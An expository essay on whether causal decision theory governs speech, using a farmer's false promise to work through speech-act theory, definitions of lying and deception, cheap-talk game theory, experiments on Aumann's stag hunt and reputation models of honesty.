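# Causal decision theory and speech: can it govern what an agent says, and do false promises count against it?

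## What is causal decision theory, and what counts as an utterance, a promise and a lie?

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational agent chooses the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed its beliefs about whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes of money. The theory is not limited to choices about money, and speaking is an act with effects, so it ought to cover speech. Suppose a farmer tells her neighbour, "Help me today and I will pay you tomorrow," while planning not to pay. If he believes her, she gets a day's work for nothing.

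The case raises two questions. The first is whether CDT can govern what the farmer says, as it would govern which field she ploughs. The second is whether recommending these words would discredit it. Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second, because a correct theory of rational choice might well recommend something nasty to an agent with nasty aims.

### The formula

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, measures the worth of an act like this:

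U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), summing over every K

A is the act under consideration, which may be an utterance. Each K is a dependency hypothesis, the philosopher David Lewis's term for a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Exactly one K is true, but the agent does not know which. P(K) is its degree of belief in K, a number between 0 and 1. u(A, K) is the value the agent places on what happens if it does A and K is true. To get U(A), the agent multiplies P(K) by u(A, K) for each K and adds up the products. It does this for every available act and picks the one with the highest total.

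For the farmer, one K is that the neighbour will help if she promises to pay and stay at home if she doesn't. A second is that he will help whatever she says, and a third is that he will stay at home whatever she says. Her words do not change which K is true, only what happens given that K.

The Ks need to describe how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, not just which outcomes occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. A farmer could reason in the same way that her neighbour will either help or not, so making him a promise is wasted effort. The mistake is to treat his helping as settled when her words may bring it about.

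The formula also doesn't specify what the agent should want. If the farmer cares about her neighbour, or hates to break her word, that is included in u and may change what CDT recommends. So "CDT recommends lying" is always a claim about CDT combined with a particular set of desires and beliefs.

Joyce adds a qualification. On his reading, the formula determines how an agent should *evaluate* its acts at a given moment, but the agent should act on that evaluation only once its beliefs reflect all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, which can include evidence about what it is about to do. The qualification makes no difference with a neighbour who simply listens and believes, but it matters when the agent's own choice is evidence of what that choice would cause.

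### Causes and news: Newcomb's problem

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's main rival, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The two theories usually agree, because an act that causes something good is also a sign of something good. They can differ because one event can be evidence of another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

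The theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

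| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as something the act cannot influence. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there, and measure value in dollars. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

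EDT replaces q with the probability of the million *given* the choice. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each kind of chooser, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. On these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

The usual complaint against CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders answer that this is an odd problem that rewards irrationality, since whatever is in the opaque box, an agent who took only that box would have got $1,000 more by taking both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

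The farmer's case, as it stands, is not a Newcomb problem. Her promise causes the neighbour to believe her, and his belief causes him to help. The promise is therefore both a cause of the help and evidence that it will come, so EDT will ordinarily rank it as CDT does. So far, any objection to making a false promise to a trusting neighbour applies to both theories. The case would become a Newcomb problem if the neighbour ignored what she said and responded instead to a forecast of whether she will pay.

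### Speaking as acting

To put an utterance in the place of A, one has to know what act it is. The standard account comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) against the assumption that to say something is always just to state something. Given suitable circumstances and a taker, a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one.

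Austin separated three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as alarming or persuading someone. The farmer says that she will pay, in saying so she promises, and by saying so she gets her neighbour into the field. Convention settles whether she has promised, but her neighbour's response determines whether she has persuaded him.

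The perlocutionary act consists of effects, so it is the obvious place to apply CDT. But Austin deliberately excluded from it the commitment a speaker takes on by promising. He held that this commitment is a conventional matter that belongs to the illocutionary act and is not one of the real consequences of speaking. CDT can still count the commitment, because u(A, K) is the value of everything that would be true if the agent did A, including that the agent would then owe someone a day's pay. However, CDT does not determine how much value the agent attaches to this. To an agent that attaches no value to owing or not owing, the commitment matters only through what other people do about it.

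### Statements of intention, promises and false promises

"I will pay" can be a mere statement of intention, an utterance that says what the speaker will do. Austin observed that someone who says "I shall" is insincere unless they have the intention when they speak, and then wondered what exactly has gone wrong if a sincere speaker later fails to act. The answer is easier for a promise, which is a statement of intention that also gives the hearer a claim to performance. If the farmer promises to pay, his neighbour can demand the money or let him off.

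Philosophers have long disagreed about where that claim comes from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys the dispute. H. L. A. Hart thought that a person who promises hands over a right, which gives the other person temporary authority over that one matter. T. M. Scanlon traced the duty to the expectation that the speaker knowingly creates in someone who wants assurance. Hobbes thought that words were too weak to bind anyone without fear of a power that punishes. His reason for keeping a promise is a penalty, which CDT's formula already counts. On Hart's account, the farmer owes the money even if nobody could ever make her pay, but the formula includes that debt only if she cares about it.

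A false promise is a promise made while the speaker plans not to keep it. Austin held that the farmer who plans not to pay still "does promise", though in bad faith, and that her promise is not even void. If promising were a private mental act that the words merely report, a missing intention would cancel the promise, and anyone who broke a promise could use that as a defence.

In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) describe a deceptive promise as an announced intention combined with a hidden commitment, where the speaker cannot carry out both. They use "promise" more broadly than is usual, for any apparent intention that the speaker has made known to others, but this description fits promises in the ordinary sense too. They also allow for an "indifferent" promise, where the speaker intends neither to do what she says nor to avoid doing it. A farmer who says "I will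 pay" without having thought about tomorrow makes a promise of this kind. She is careless with her word, but she has not made a false promise in the strict sense. Neither has a farmer who fully means to pay and changes her mind overnight, because the promise she breaks was sincere when she made it.

### Lying and deceiving

Austin thought that a false promise is not a lie. "I promise" is not a report, so it cannot be a false one, and at most it *implies* something false, namely that the speaker intends to perform. But he also held that promising without intending to perform is parallel to asserting without believing, and that the insincerity is the same in both. The logician van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, counts announcing an action one does not intend to perform as a lie. He takes this to be what economists mean by "cheap talk", though the term covers any message,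 true or false, that binds nobody and does not itself affect anyone's payoff. The disagreement matters little here, because "I will pay", taken as a statement of what the farmer plans, is false and she knows it.

The economist Joel Sobel defines lying and deception separately. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), he models a sender who knows the true state of the world and a receiver who does not. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the true state is one of these". Such a message is a lie if the sender believes that the true state is not among them. This definition does not depend on what the receiver will think or what the sender hopes he will think, whereas van Ditmarsch's requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the falsehood. Sobel defends leaving intention out partly by citing an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight stories.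 The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors influenced the judgments, but the four stories that people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement false.

Sobel defines deception by its effect on the receiver's beliefs. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. This means that the receiver's beliefs after the actual message must be a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced and some beliefs that give the true state no chance at all. Suppose the farmer plans not to pay her neighbour. If she said nothing about pay, he would think it 60 per cent likely that she plans not to pay him. After she says "I will pay you tomorrow", he thinks it only 20 per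 cent likely. The promise is deceptive because his beliefs are now a mixture of one-third what he would have believed without it and two-thirds certainty that she plans to pay.

A lie need not deceive anyone. Letters of recommendation overstate candidates' abilities, but if readers expect this and discount the praise accurately, the lies leave nobody with less accurate beliefs. A receiver who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it either. A speaker can also deceive someone without lying. If the farmer truthfully tells the neighbour that she paid everyone who worked for her last year, and lets him conclude that she will pay him this year, she has misled him without saying anything false.

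Sobel's definition of deception is broad. It compares a message with the best the sender could have done, so a farmer who just keeps quiet about her plan also deceives her neighbour if he would have believed a frank admission. Some people will find that too strict, but the definition has the advantage of separating deception from harm. Sobel calls a message *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a decision that turned out better for him. A doctor who hides a painful diagnosis may deceive a patient without damaging him. The farmer both deceives and damages her neighbour, who would have stayed at home had he known.

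### The utterance, the plan and the later act

One could assess the farmer's utterance on the first day, her plan while she speaks, or her later act of paying or refusing. These can vary independently. She may promise sincerely and refuse the next day, or promise falsely and then, after a bad night, pay. In the second case the neighbour has no complaint about his money, but the promise was still insincere.

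CDT applies its formula separately to the utterance and the later act, because the agent chooses them at different times and can influence different things each time. When the farmer speaks, she can still influence whether the neighbour helps. By the next morning he has done the work, and nothing she does with her money can change that. Sobel's model distinguishes the sender's message, which can hurt the receiver only by changing what he does, from the sender's action, which can hurt him directly. The farmer's promise harms the neighbour by getting him to spend a day in the field, and her refusal to pay deprives him of his wages. Her plan is harder to classify, since it is not obvious that an agent can choose an intention the way it chooses a sentence.

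Much of the dispute over CDT and false promises is about whether the fault lies in the utterance or in the later act. If it lies in the utterance, the remedy is for the farmer to stay silent or admit her plan, and she will probably not get the help. If it lies in the later act, the lie is more of a symptom, because a farmer who knows that she will refuse to pay cannot honestly promise to pay, but could if she were going to. Functional decision theory, a rival on which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, differs from CDT mainly over these later acts. Defenders of CDT can borrow a reply from Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of that reply, it can be rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is not rational when the moment comes. Applied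 to the farmer, the reply would be that she may have had good reason to make herself into someone who pays, but that refusing is still the rational act for her if she never did.

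## How does causal decision theory choose what to say, and when are its words believed?

CDT values an utterance by its effects. The farmer's words affect what her neighbour believes about payment, his belief affects whether he helps, and whether he helps affects what she gains.

Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he will help if she doesn't mention pay, and a 0.7 chance if she says "I will pay". His help is worth 100 to her, and paying him would cost her 30. In terms of dependency hypotheses, she might think it 20 per cent likely that he will help whatever she says, 50 per cent likely that he will help only if she promises to pay, and 30 per cent likely that he will stay at home regardless. If she is not going to pay, the sums are:

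U("I will pay") = 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

U(silence) = 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 20

CDT therefore recommends the promise. All of the promise's advantage comes from the hypothesis that he will help only if she promises, because her words change nothing under the other hypotheses.

If he has helped, paying him the next day leaves her with 100 − 30 = 70, and refusing leaves her with 100. If she cares only about the work and the money, CDT recommends refusing. She can foresee this when she speaks, so the first sum leaves out the 30.

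The promise would also have been her best utterance if she had been going to pay, because it would have been worth 0.7 × 70 = 49, which is still more than 20. More generally, if r is her probability of paying once he has helped, the promise is worth 0.7 × (100 − 30r), or 70 − 21r, which is never less than 49. So she says "I will pay" whatever she expects to do. The calculation gives no weight to whether a sentence is true or false in itself. If the true sentence "My barn is about to fall down" would raise the chance of help to 0.8, CDT would recommend saying that instead, because it would be worth 80 rather than 70.

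### A hearer who knows the speaker's incentives

The neighbour may be able to do these sums too. Suppose he knows that some farmers always pay for help and others never do, but can't tell which kind he is dealing with. Let p(m) be the probability that he helps after hearing message m. A farmer who won't pay expects 100 × p(m), and a farmer who will pay expects 70 × p(m), so both want the message with the highest p(m). If "I will pay" had the highest p(m), every farmer would say it.

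But then he would learn nothing from hearing it. If he thought beforehand that six farmers in ten pay, he should still think so afterwards, so he might as well decide on that figure alone. Once he does, p(m) is the same for every message. The farmer no longer gains by picking one message over another, so her words need not have any connection with her plan, and he is right to disregard them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because each of them is doing the best they can given what the other does.

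If the neighbour's chance of helping is 0.2 whatever the farmer says, then "I will pay", "I will not pay" and a remark about the weather are all worth 20. The theory is the same as before, but the farmer's beliefs have changed. She has moved 50 per cent of her credence from the hypothesis that a promise would bring him out to the hypothesis that he will stay at home whatever she says. CDT gives her no reason either to lie to such a neighbour or to tell him the truth.

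Sobel points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that this equilibrium can involve many lies. This would happen if all farmers said "I will pay" out of habit.

Listeners can still have reason to believe cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that economists who ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is cheap confuse having no direct effect on payoffs with having no effect. Talk affects payoffs by changing what listeners do, and a misinformed listener often does something that is bad for the speaker too. In their example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job, and only she knows whether her ability is high or low. If she will enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company has no reason to doubt her.

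Even here, babbling is an equilibrium. The company could ignore Sally and always give her the undemanding job, in which case she might as well talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd as a prediction. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, listeners may disbelieve a message, but they shouldn't fail to understand it. If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she is in the farmer's position, and the company won't believe her when she says "my ability is high".

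### Partly shared interests

Most conversations fall somewhere between these extremes. In the standard analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a speaker who knows a number that the hearer doesn't. The hearer then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose Sally's ability is a number t, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company wants to set the demands of her job at exactly t. Sally would like them set at t + 0.1, because harder jobs pay more, but she doesn't want a job she can't handle. She can't credibly report her exact ability. If the company believed her figure, she would add 0.1 to it. If the company subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, and so on.

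She can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose she says only whether her ability is below or above 0.3, and the company sets the demands at the middle of the range she names, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like 0.4, halfway between the two, so she doesn't mind which she gets. If it is lower she prefers 0.15, and if it is higher she prefers 0.65. She therefore tells the truth in every case. She would still like to exaggerate a little, but with only two things to say, any exaggeration would be a large one.

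If she wants the demands set b above her ability, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2b. The lower range shrinks as b grows and disappears when b reaches 1/4, leaving only babbling. Crawford and Sobel proved that informative talk always takes this form in their model, with the speaker in effect reporting which interval the truth lies in. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the hearer does better when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

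The speaker's freedom to lie leaves her worse off on average. Sobel notes that in a broad class of these games, before she learns the truth, she would expect to do better with a fully informed hearer than in any equilibrium. If Sally's loss is the square of the distance between the job she gets and the one she wants, it averages 0.01 when the company always knows her ability, and about 0.04 with the two vague messages. She can't get the 0.01 by resolving to be exact, because if the company believed her exact figures, she would do better by inflating them. The company knows that a CDT agent would do this, so it wouldn't believe her exact figures.

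The farmer can't use vagueness in this way, because she always wants her neighbour to be as confident of payment as possible, whereas Sally doesn't want the company to overrate her by too much. No vaguer version of "I will pay" would appeal to farmers who will pay but not to those who won't.

### Talk about what the speaker will do

Sally's ability is fixed before she speaks, but the farmer speaks before choosing what to pay, and what she says may affect which choice is best for her. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to a statement of intention. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to act on it once the hearer believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

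Their example of a statement that passes both tests comes from a game of pure coordination. Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and the town has several restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe her, because she would eat alone, so he has no reason to doubt her. A CDT agent in Susan's place tells the truth, even though it gives truth no weight, because it would eat alone if it misled Roberto.

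Now suppose Susan and Roberto are business partners who each choose between high and low effort. If both choose high effort, they get 7 each, and if both choose low effort, they get 6 each. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Roberto does, Susan gets 1 more from low effort, and the same is true for him. Her statement "I will put in high effort" fails both tests, because she would have no reason to honour it if he believed it, and she would like him to work hard whatever she plans to do.

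The farmer's "I will pay" also fails both tests, but a neighbour who believed it would have a reason to help her, so she could exploit his trust. Susan can't exploit Roberto's trust, at least if he cares only about the payoffs listed, because he would do better with low effort even if he believed her completely.

Amadae (2018), in *Game theory, cheap talk and post-truth politics*, argues that a promise can't motivate anyone in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs already include everything the players care about and saying "I promise" doesn't change them. Amadae treats this as a limit of game theory in particular, and accepts that decision theory, broadly understood, can allow for a preference for keeping promises. CDT certainly can. If breaking her word would lower Susan's payoff by more than 1, she would no longer gain from low effort after promising high effort, so she would no longer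 be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Aumann's game

A statement can also pass one test and fail the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this possibility in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin tell his example as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. The table lists Artemis's payoff first and Calliope's second.

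| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Let p be Artemis's probability that Calliope will hunt stag. Hunting stag is worth 9p to Artemis, and hunting rabbits is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Hunting stag is better only if p is more than 7/8.

Suppose Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." The statement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signalling, because Artemis would say the same thing if she planned to hunt rabbits. With Calliope hunting stag, Artemis would have the rabbits to herself and get 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes this conclusion and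 tests it.

CDT agrees with Aumann about what Artemis will say, but what she does next depends on how far she expects Calliope to believe her. Suppose Artemis expects her words to raise p from 0.3 to 0.6. Hunting rabbits is then worth 7.6, compared with 7.3 if she had kept quiet, and hunting stag is worth only 5.4, so she announces stag and hunts rabbits. If she expects her words to raise p to 0.95 instead, stag is worth 8.55 and rabbits 7.95, so she announces stag and hunts it. Her announcement is therefore true only if she expects enough trust, and the payoffs don't determine whether the hunters start with trust or distrust. The farmer's promise is different because paying her neighbour never becomes her best act, however firmly he believes her.

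Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway. They pointed out that two competing firms are in a similar position when one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm wants its rival to cut output, whether or not it plans to cut its own. Competition authorities still take such talk seriously, though they could safely ignore it if this incentive made it useless.

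Charness ran the experiment with 252 people in Barcelona. In each round, one member of a pair marked their intended act on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Partners changed every round. He used three versions of the stag hunt, one of them with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In another treatment the sender had to choose an act before writing the message, because the economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument was compelling only when the choice came first. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written.

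| Treatment | Senders who announced the cooperative act | Of these, senders who chose it | Of these, pairs in which both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunts, message then act | 315 of 330 | 296 | 282 |
| Stag hunt, act then message | 147 of 180 | 84 | 68 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then act | 71 of 90 | 7 | 1 |

Without messages, both players in the stag hunts cooperated only 16 per cent of the time, so a message that came first carried a good deal of information. A habit of keeping one's written word can't explain this, because in the prisoner's dilemma only 7 of the 71 who announced cooperation then cooperated.

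With Aumann's own payoffs, 79 of the 89 senders who announced stag (88.8 per cent) went on to hunt it. Stag is the better choice for a receiver only if the chance that the sender will hunt it is above 87.5 per cent, so receivers were only just justified in trusting the message. The senders had a stronger reason to hunt stag, because 85 of the 89 receivers hunted it after reading the message. CDT agents with accurate beliefs about these people would have announced stag, kept their word and trusted each other.

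Other evidence is more favourable to Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2001), found that agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to cooperate. Charness reports that in an earlier version of their study, players announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when nobody could send messages. When Charness repeated the game with their payoffs, both players cooperated in 101 of 120 pairs. In his version only one player sent a message, on paper, whereas Clark and colleagues had both players send one. He couldn't say whether the difference in messaging or the choice of subjects explained the gap.

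Aumann was right about the incentive but wrong to infer that the message must be uninformative. He overlooked or discounted the possibility that a speaker who expects to be trusted has a reason to become trustworthy. How often people trust each other in such games seems to depend on details that aren't reflected in the payoffs.

### Does lying depend on a practice of truthfulness?

The discussion so far has treated speech as one more way of getting what one wants. The philosopher John Searle thinks this misdescribes what speakers do, and Amadae contrasts his view with David Lewis's.

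As Amadae presents Searle's argument, a speaker has to intend to communicate in order to say something meaningful, and that involves presenting the words as fitting the world. Someone who believes or asserts something is committed to its truth. A liar relies on this commitment while violating it. Amadae imagines an office worker who tells a colleague "It is not raining" on a wet day, so that she will leave her umbrella behind and he can take it. The trick works only because the sentence has a settled meaning and people who say it are normally trying to tell the truth. Lying therefore depends on a practice of truthfulness. Searle also holds that speakers have an obligation to tell the truth and keep their promises, which gives them a reason to do so whatever they want.

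Amadae adds an example from the philosopher Joseph Heath to show what goes wrong without such an obligation. A builder calls out "block" or "slab", and an assistant brings what he asks for. Then the builder learns that he will be paid by the hour, while the assistant is still paid by the job. The builder now gains by sometimes calling for the wrong thing. According to Heath, this incentive alone makes everything the builder says meaningless.

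Lewis thought that truthfulness could be explained without assuming any such obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means, and trusting if they believe what others tell them in it. A community speaks the language when everyone is truthful and trusting in it, everyone expects this of the others, and this expectation gives each of them a reason to do the same. His first version, in 1969, required only truthfulness, but Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis later added trust. Adding trust makes it easier to see how the convention sustains itself, because speakers have a reason to be truthful if hearers will act on what they say, and hearers have a reason to trust truthful speakers.

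Lewis did not deny that people also have a duty to be truthful. In a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014), a course on his work, he agrees that truthfulness is a social contract "among decent men" and adds that it can also be a convention.

Lewis's account works well for Susan and Roberto, because Susan expects Roberto to trust her and so has a reason to name the restaurant she is really going to. It doesn't work for the farmer, who has a reason to lie because she expects her neighbour to trust her. Lewis knew that people might want others to tell the truth while preferring to lie themselves. Amadae reports that Lewis relied on the claim that members of a linguistic community are "habitually truthful", and objects that this assumes the habit he was supposed to explain.

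The objection is fair where interests conflict, but it doesn't threaten the whole account. In Heath's example, the builder's "slab" still means slab, and his trick depends on the assistant understanding the word and fetching one. But the assistant no longer has a reason to rely on him. The word can keep its meaning because of all the other occasions when builders do want what they ask for. If nine statements in ten come from people who gain by telling the truth, a hearer who believes everything will be right at least nine times in ten, which is good enough for many purposes. A practice of truthfulness can survive a fair number of liars, and CDT agents could keep one going wherever they have enough interests in common. But Lewis can't show that the farmer has a reason to be truthful.

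Searle is right that lying depends on the practice of promising, and a defender of CDT can accept this. Nobody would believe the farmer if other farmers weren't honest. But a counterfeiter also depends on genuine banknotes, and that doesn't make forgery unprofitable. One false promise barely affects the practice, and CDT counts only the effects of the farmer's own act. If every speaker reasoned like this, hearers would stop listening and everyone would be worse off. The speakers would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and none of them could escape it just by being honest.

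So Searle needs the further, much more controversial claim that an obligation can give the farmer a reason that doesn't depend on her desires. *Rational action entails rational desire* (2003), a critical review of Searle's book, denies that such reasons are part of the concept of rationality. If Searle is right about them, EDT has the same problem as CDT, since it also ranks acts by what the agent values. A weaker idea of commitment avoids this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who puts her authority behind an assertion and suffers some social humiliation if it turns out false. CDT can count that humiliation like any other consequence.

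### Separate rules for truthfulness

One could also leave the account of consequences unchanged and add separate rules about honesty. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) built a computer model that makes the two easy to compare. It treats an utterance as an action and uses causal rules to determine what follows from it.

The test case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist interrogators demand that a prisoner, Pablo, tell them where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. If the interrogators find Pablo's answer credible, they search the place he names and kill Ramon if he is there. The model assigns a value of −4 to a killing and −3 to a lesser harm, then adds up these values for each course of action. It can calculate the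 consequences from Pablo's beliefs or from the facts.

The calculation from Pablo's beliefs resembles CDT, except that it uses no probabilities, because Pablo either believes something or doesn't, and its values are moral ones rather than whatever he happens to want. The only plan it selects is to say that Ramon is in Madrid and then slip away while the interrogators go to look. Like the farmer's promise, the lie gets part of its value from a later act that it makes possible. The total value is the same whether or not the statement is false. Icard and colleagues mention that a lie could count as a bad consequence in itself, but here they treat this as negligible compared with a death.

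The honesty rules depend instead on whether the speaker believes what he asserts. The strictest, taken from Kant, forbids every lie. Of the two milder rules, one permits a lie when the hearer doesn't deserve the truth, and the other permits one when telling the truth would lead to something worse. The milder rules differ when the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who has a private motive for killing Ramon. In the model, the friend deserves the truth because he isn't a murderer by nature, so the first rule forbids lying to him, but the second permits it because the truth would still get Ramon killed.

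Following such rules can lead to worse outcomes, and the rules can conflict. In the model, the strict rule and a rule against enabling a killing together forbid every answer Pablo could give, because he may neither lie nor say what he believes to be true.

Icard and colleagues leave promises for future work, but one can apply the strict rule to the farmer by treating "I will pay" as an assertion about what she will do. The rule then removes that sentence from her options before she compares them. Silence, worth 20, is then better than admitting that she won't pay, unless her frankness impresses her neighbour. The rule therefore leaves her 50 worse off. If her neighbour ignores everything she says, all her messages are worth 20 and the consequences give her no reason to prefer a true one, but the rule still forbids the lie.

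The group's second paper, *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), deals with speakers who were honest but mistaken. In its example, a legal assistant tells a client that he has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is 15. The strict rule against lying never requires a correction, because whether a statement breaks it depends on what the speaker believed when making it. The paper therefore adds a rule of persistent honesty, which forbids letting someone go on believing a statement that the speaker no longer believes. Consequentialism also requires the correction while the client can still meet the deadline. Once the deadline has passed, a correction prevents no harm, and only the persistent rule requires it.

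The same difference would arise if a farmer sincerely promised to pay her neighbour and then changed her mind. If she changed it while he was still on his way to the field, a consequentialist who counted his lost day would want her to tell him. If she changed it overnight, after he had done the work, telling him at once might change nothing, but the persistent rule would still require it. If she cared only about the work and the money, CDT would not recommend telling him in time to turn back, and would give her no reason to tell him afterwards.

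## Do reputation and the costs of lying make such a speaker honest?

The farmer refuses to pay because nothing she cares about depends on paying, but that changes if she will need help again. David Hume described a very similar case in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbours have corn that ripens on different days. Each needs the other's labour, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. Hume thought that people invented promises to solve this problem. In his account, a promise is a form of words by which the speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it.

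CDT can count this penalty without being modified, because the penalty consists of ordinary effects of the farmer's refusal to pay. If she refuses, her neighbour tells others, they stop believing her, and she gets less help in later years. Such effects can be large. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives the example of the bank First Boston, where Archibald Cox Jr. defaulted on a promise to pay staff high bonuses in the early 1990s, and many key people left for its rival Merrill Lynch.

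### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose a speaker gains g by breaking a promise, and being believed is worth v to her in each period. Let q be the chance that somebody notices the breach. Her discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value she now places on getting 1 in the next period.

If somebody notices, nobody believes her again. She loses v in the next period, which is worth δv to her now, then v in the period after that, worth δ²v, and so on. The total is δv / (1 − δ). She suffers this loss only with probability q, so CDT recommends keeping the promise if

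g ≤ q × δ × v / (1 − δ)

Suppose that g is 100, v is 20 and δ is 0.9. Her credibility is then worth 0.9 × 20 / 0.1, or 180. If q is 0.5, her expected loss from breaking the promise is 90, which is less than g, so she breaks it. She keeps it if q is 0.6, because the expected loss is then 108. The same inequality determines whether she would do better to break every such promise until somebody notices.

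The original farmer is easier to keep honest. She saves only 30 by refusing to pay. She expects 49 a season if her neighbours believe her and she pays, compared with 20 if they disregard her, so v is 29. With δ at 0.9, she should pay as long as the chance of discovery is above 11.5 per cent. The false promise was her best option in the earlier calculation only because that calculation left out future seasons.

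Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives a special case for a seller whose customers always notice poor quality. When a good product is worth 1 to buyers and costs e to make, the seller stays honest if δ is greater than e. But he adds that there is also an equilibrium in which buyers never trust the seller, just as there is one in which hearers ignore cheap talk. The value v depends on people responding to the speaker's record. If they would disbelieve her whatever she had done, v would be zero and she would have no reason to keep her word.

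### Hidden breaches, large stakes and last rounds

Since the penalty depends on q, CDT also gives the farmer a reason to lower q. If she can easily stop her neighbour from talking, it recommends refusing to pay and keeping him quiet. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) examines an extreme version of this, in which a long-lived player can erase past actions from the record that later partners see. It shows that when erasing is easy enough, an opportunist who expects to be around for a long time gains almost nothing from a good reputation, even if some players are honest and never erase anything.

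A dishonest seller can achieve much the same by changing names. Cabral points out that if a new name costs nothing, the seller can win trust, sell rubbish at a high price, disappear and start again. Buyers who foresee this won't trust any new name. The remedy is to make starting again expensive, for example through an advertising campaign. If skimping saves the seller 50 and δ is 0.9, a new name has to cost more than about 56.

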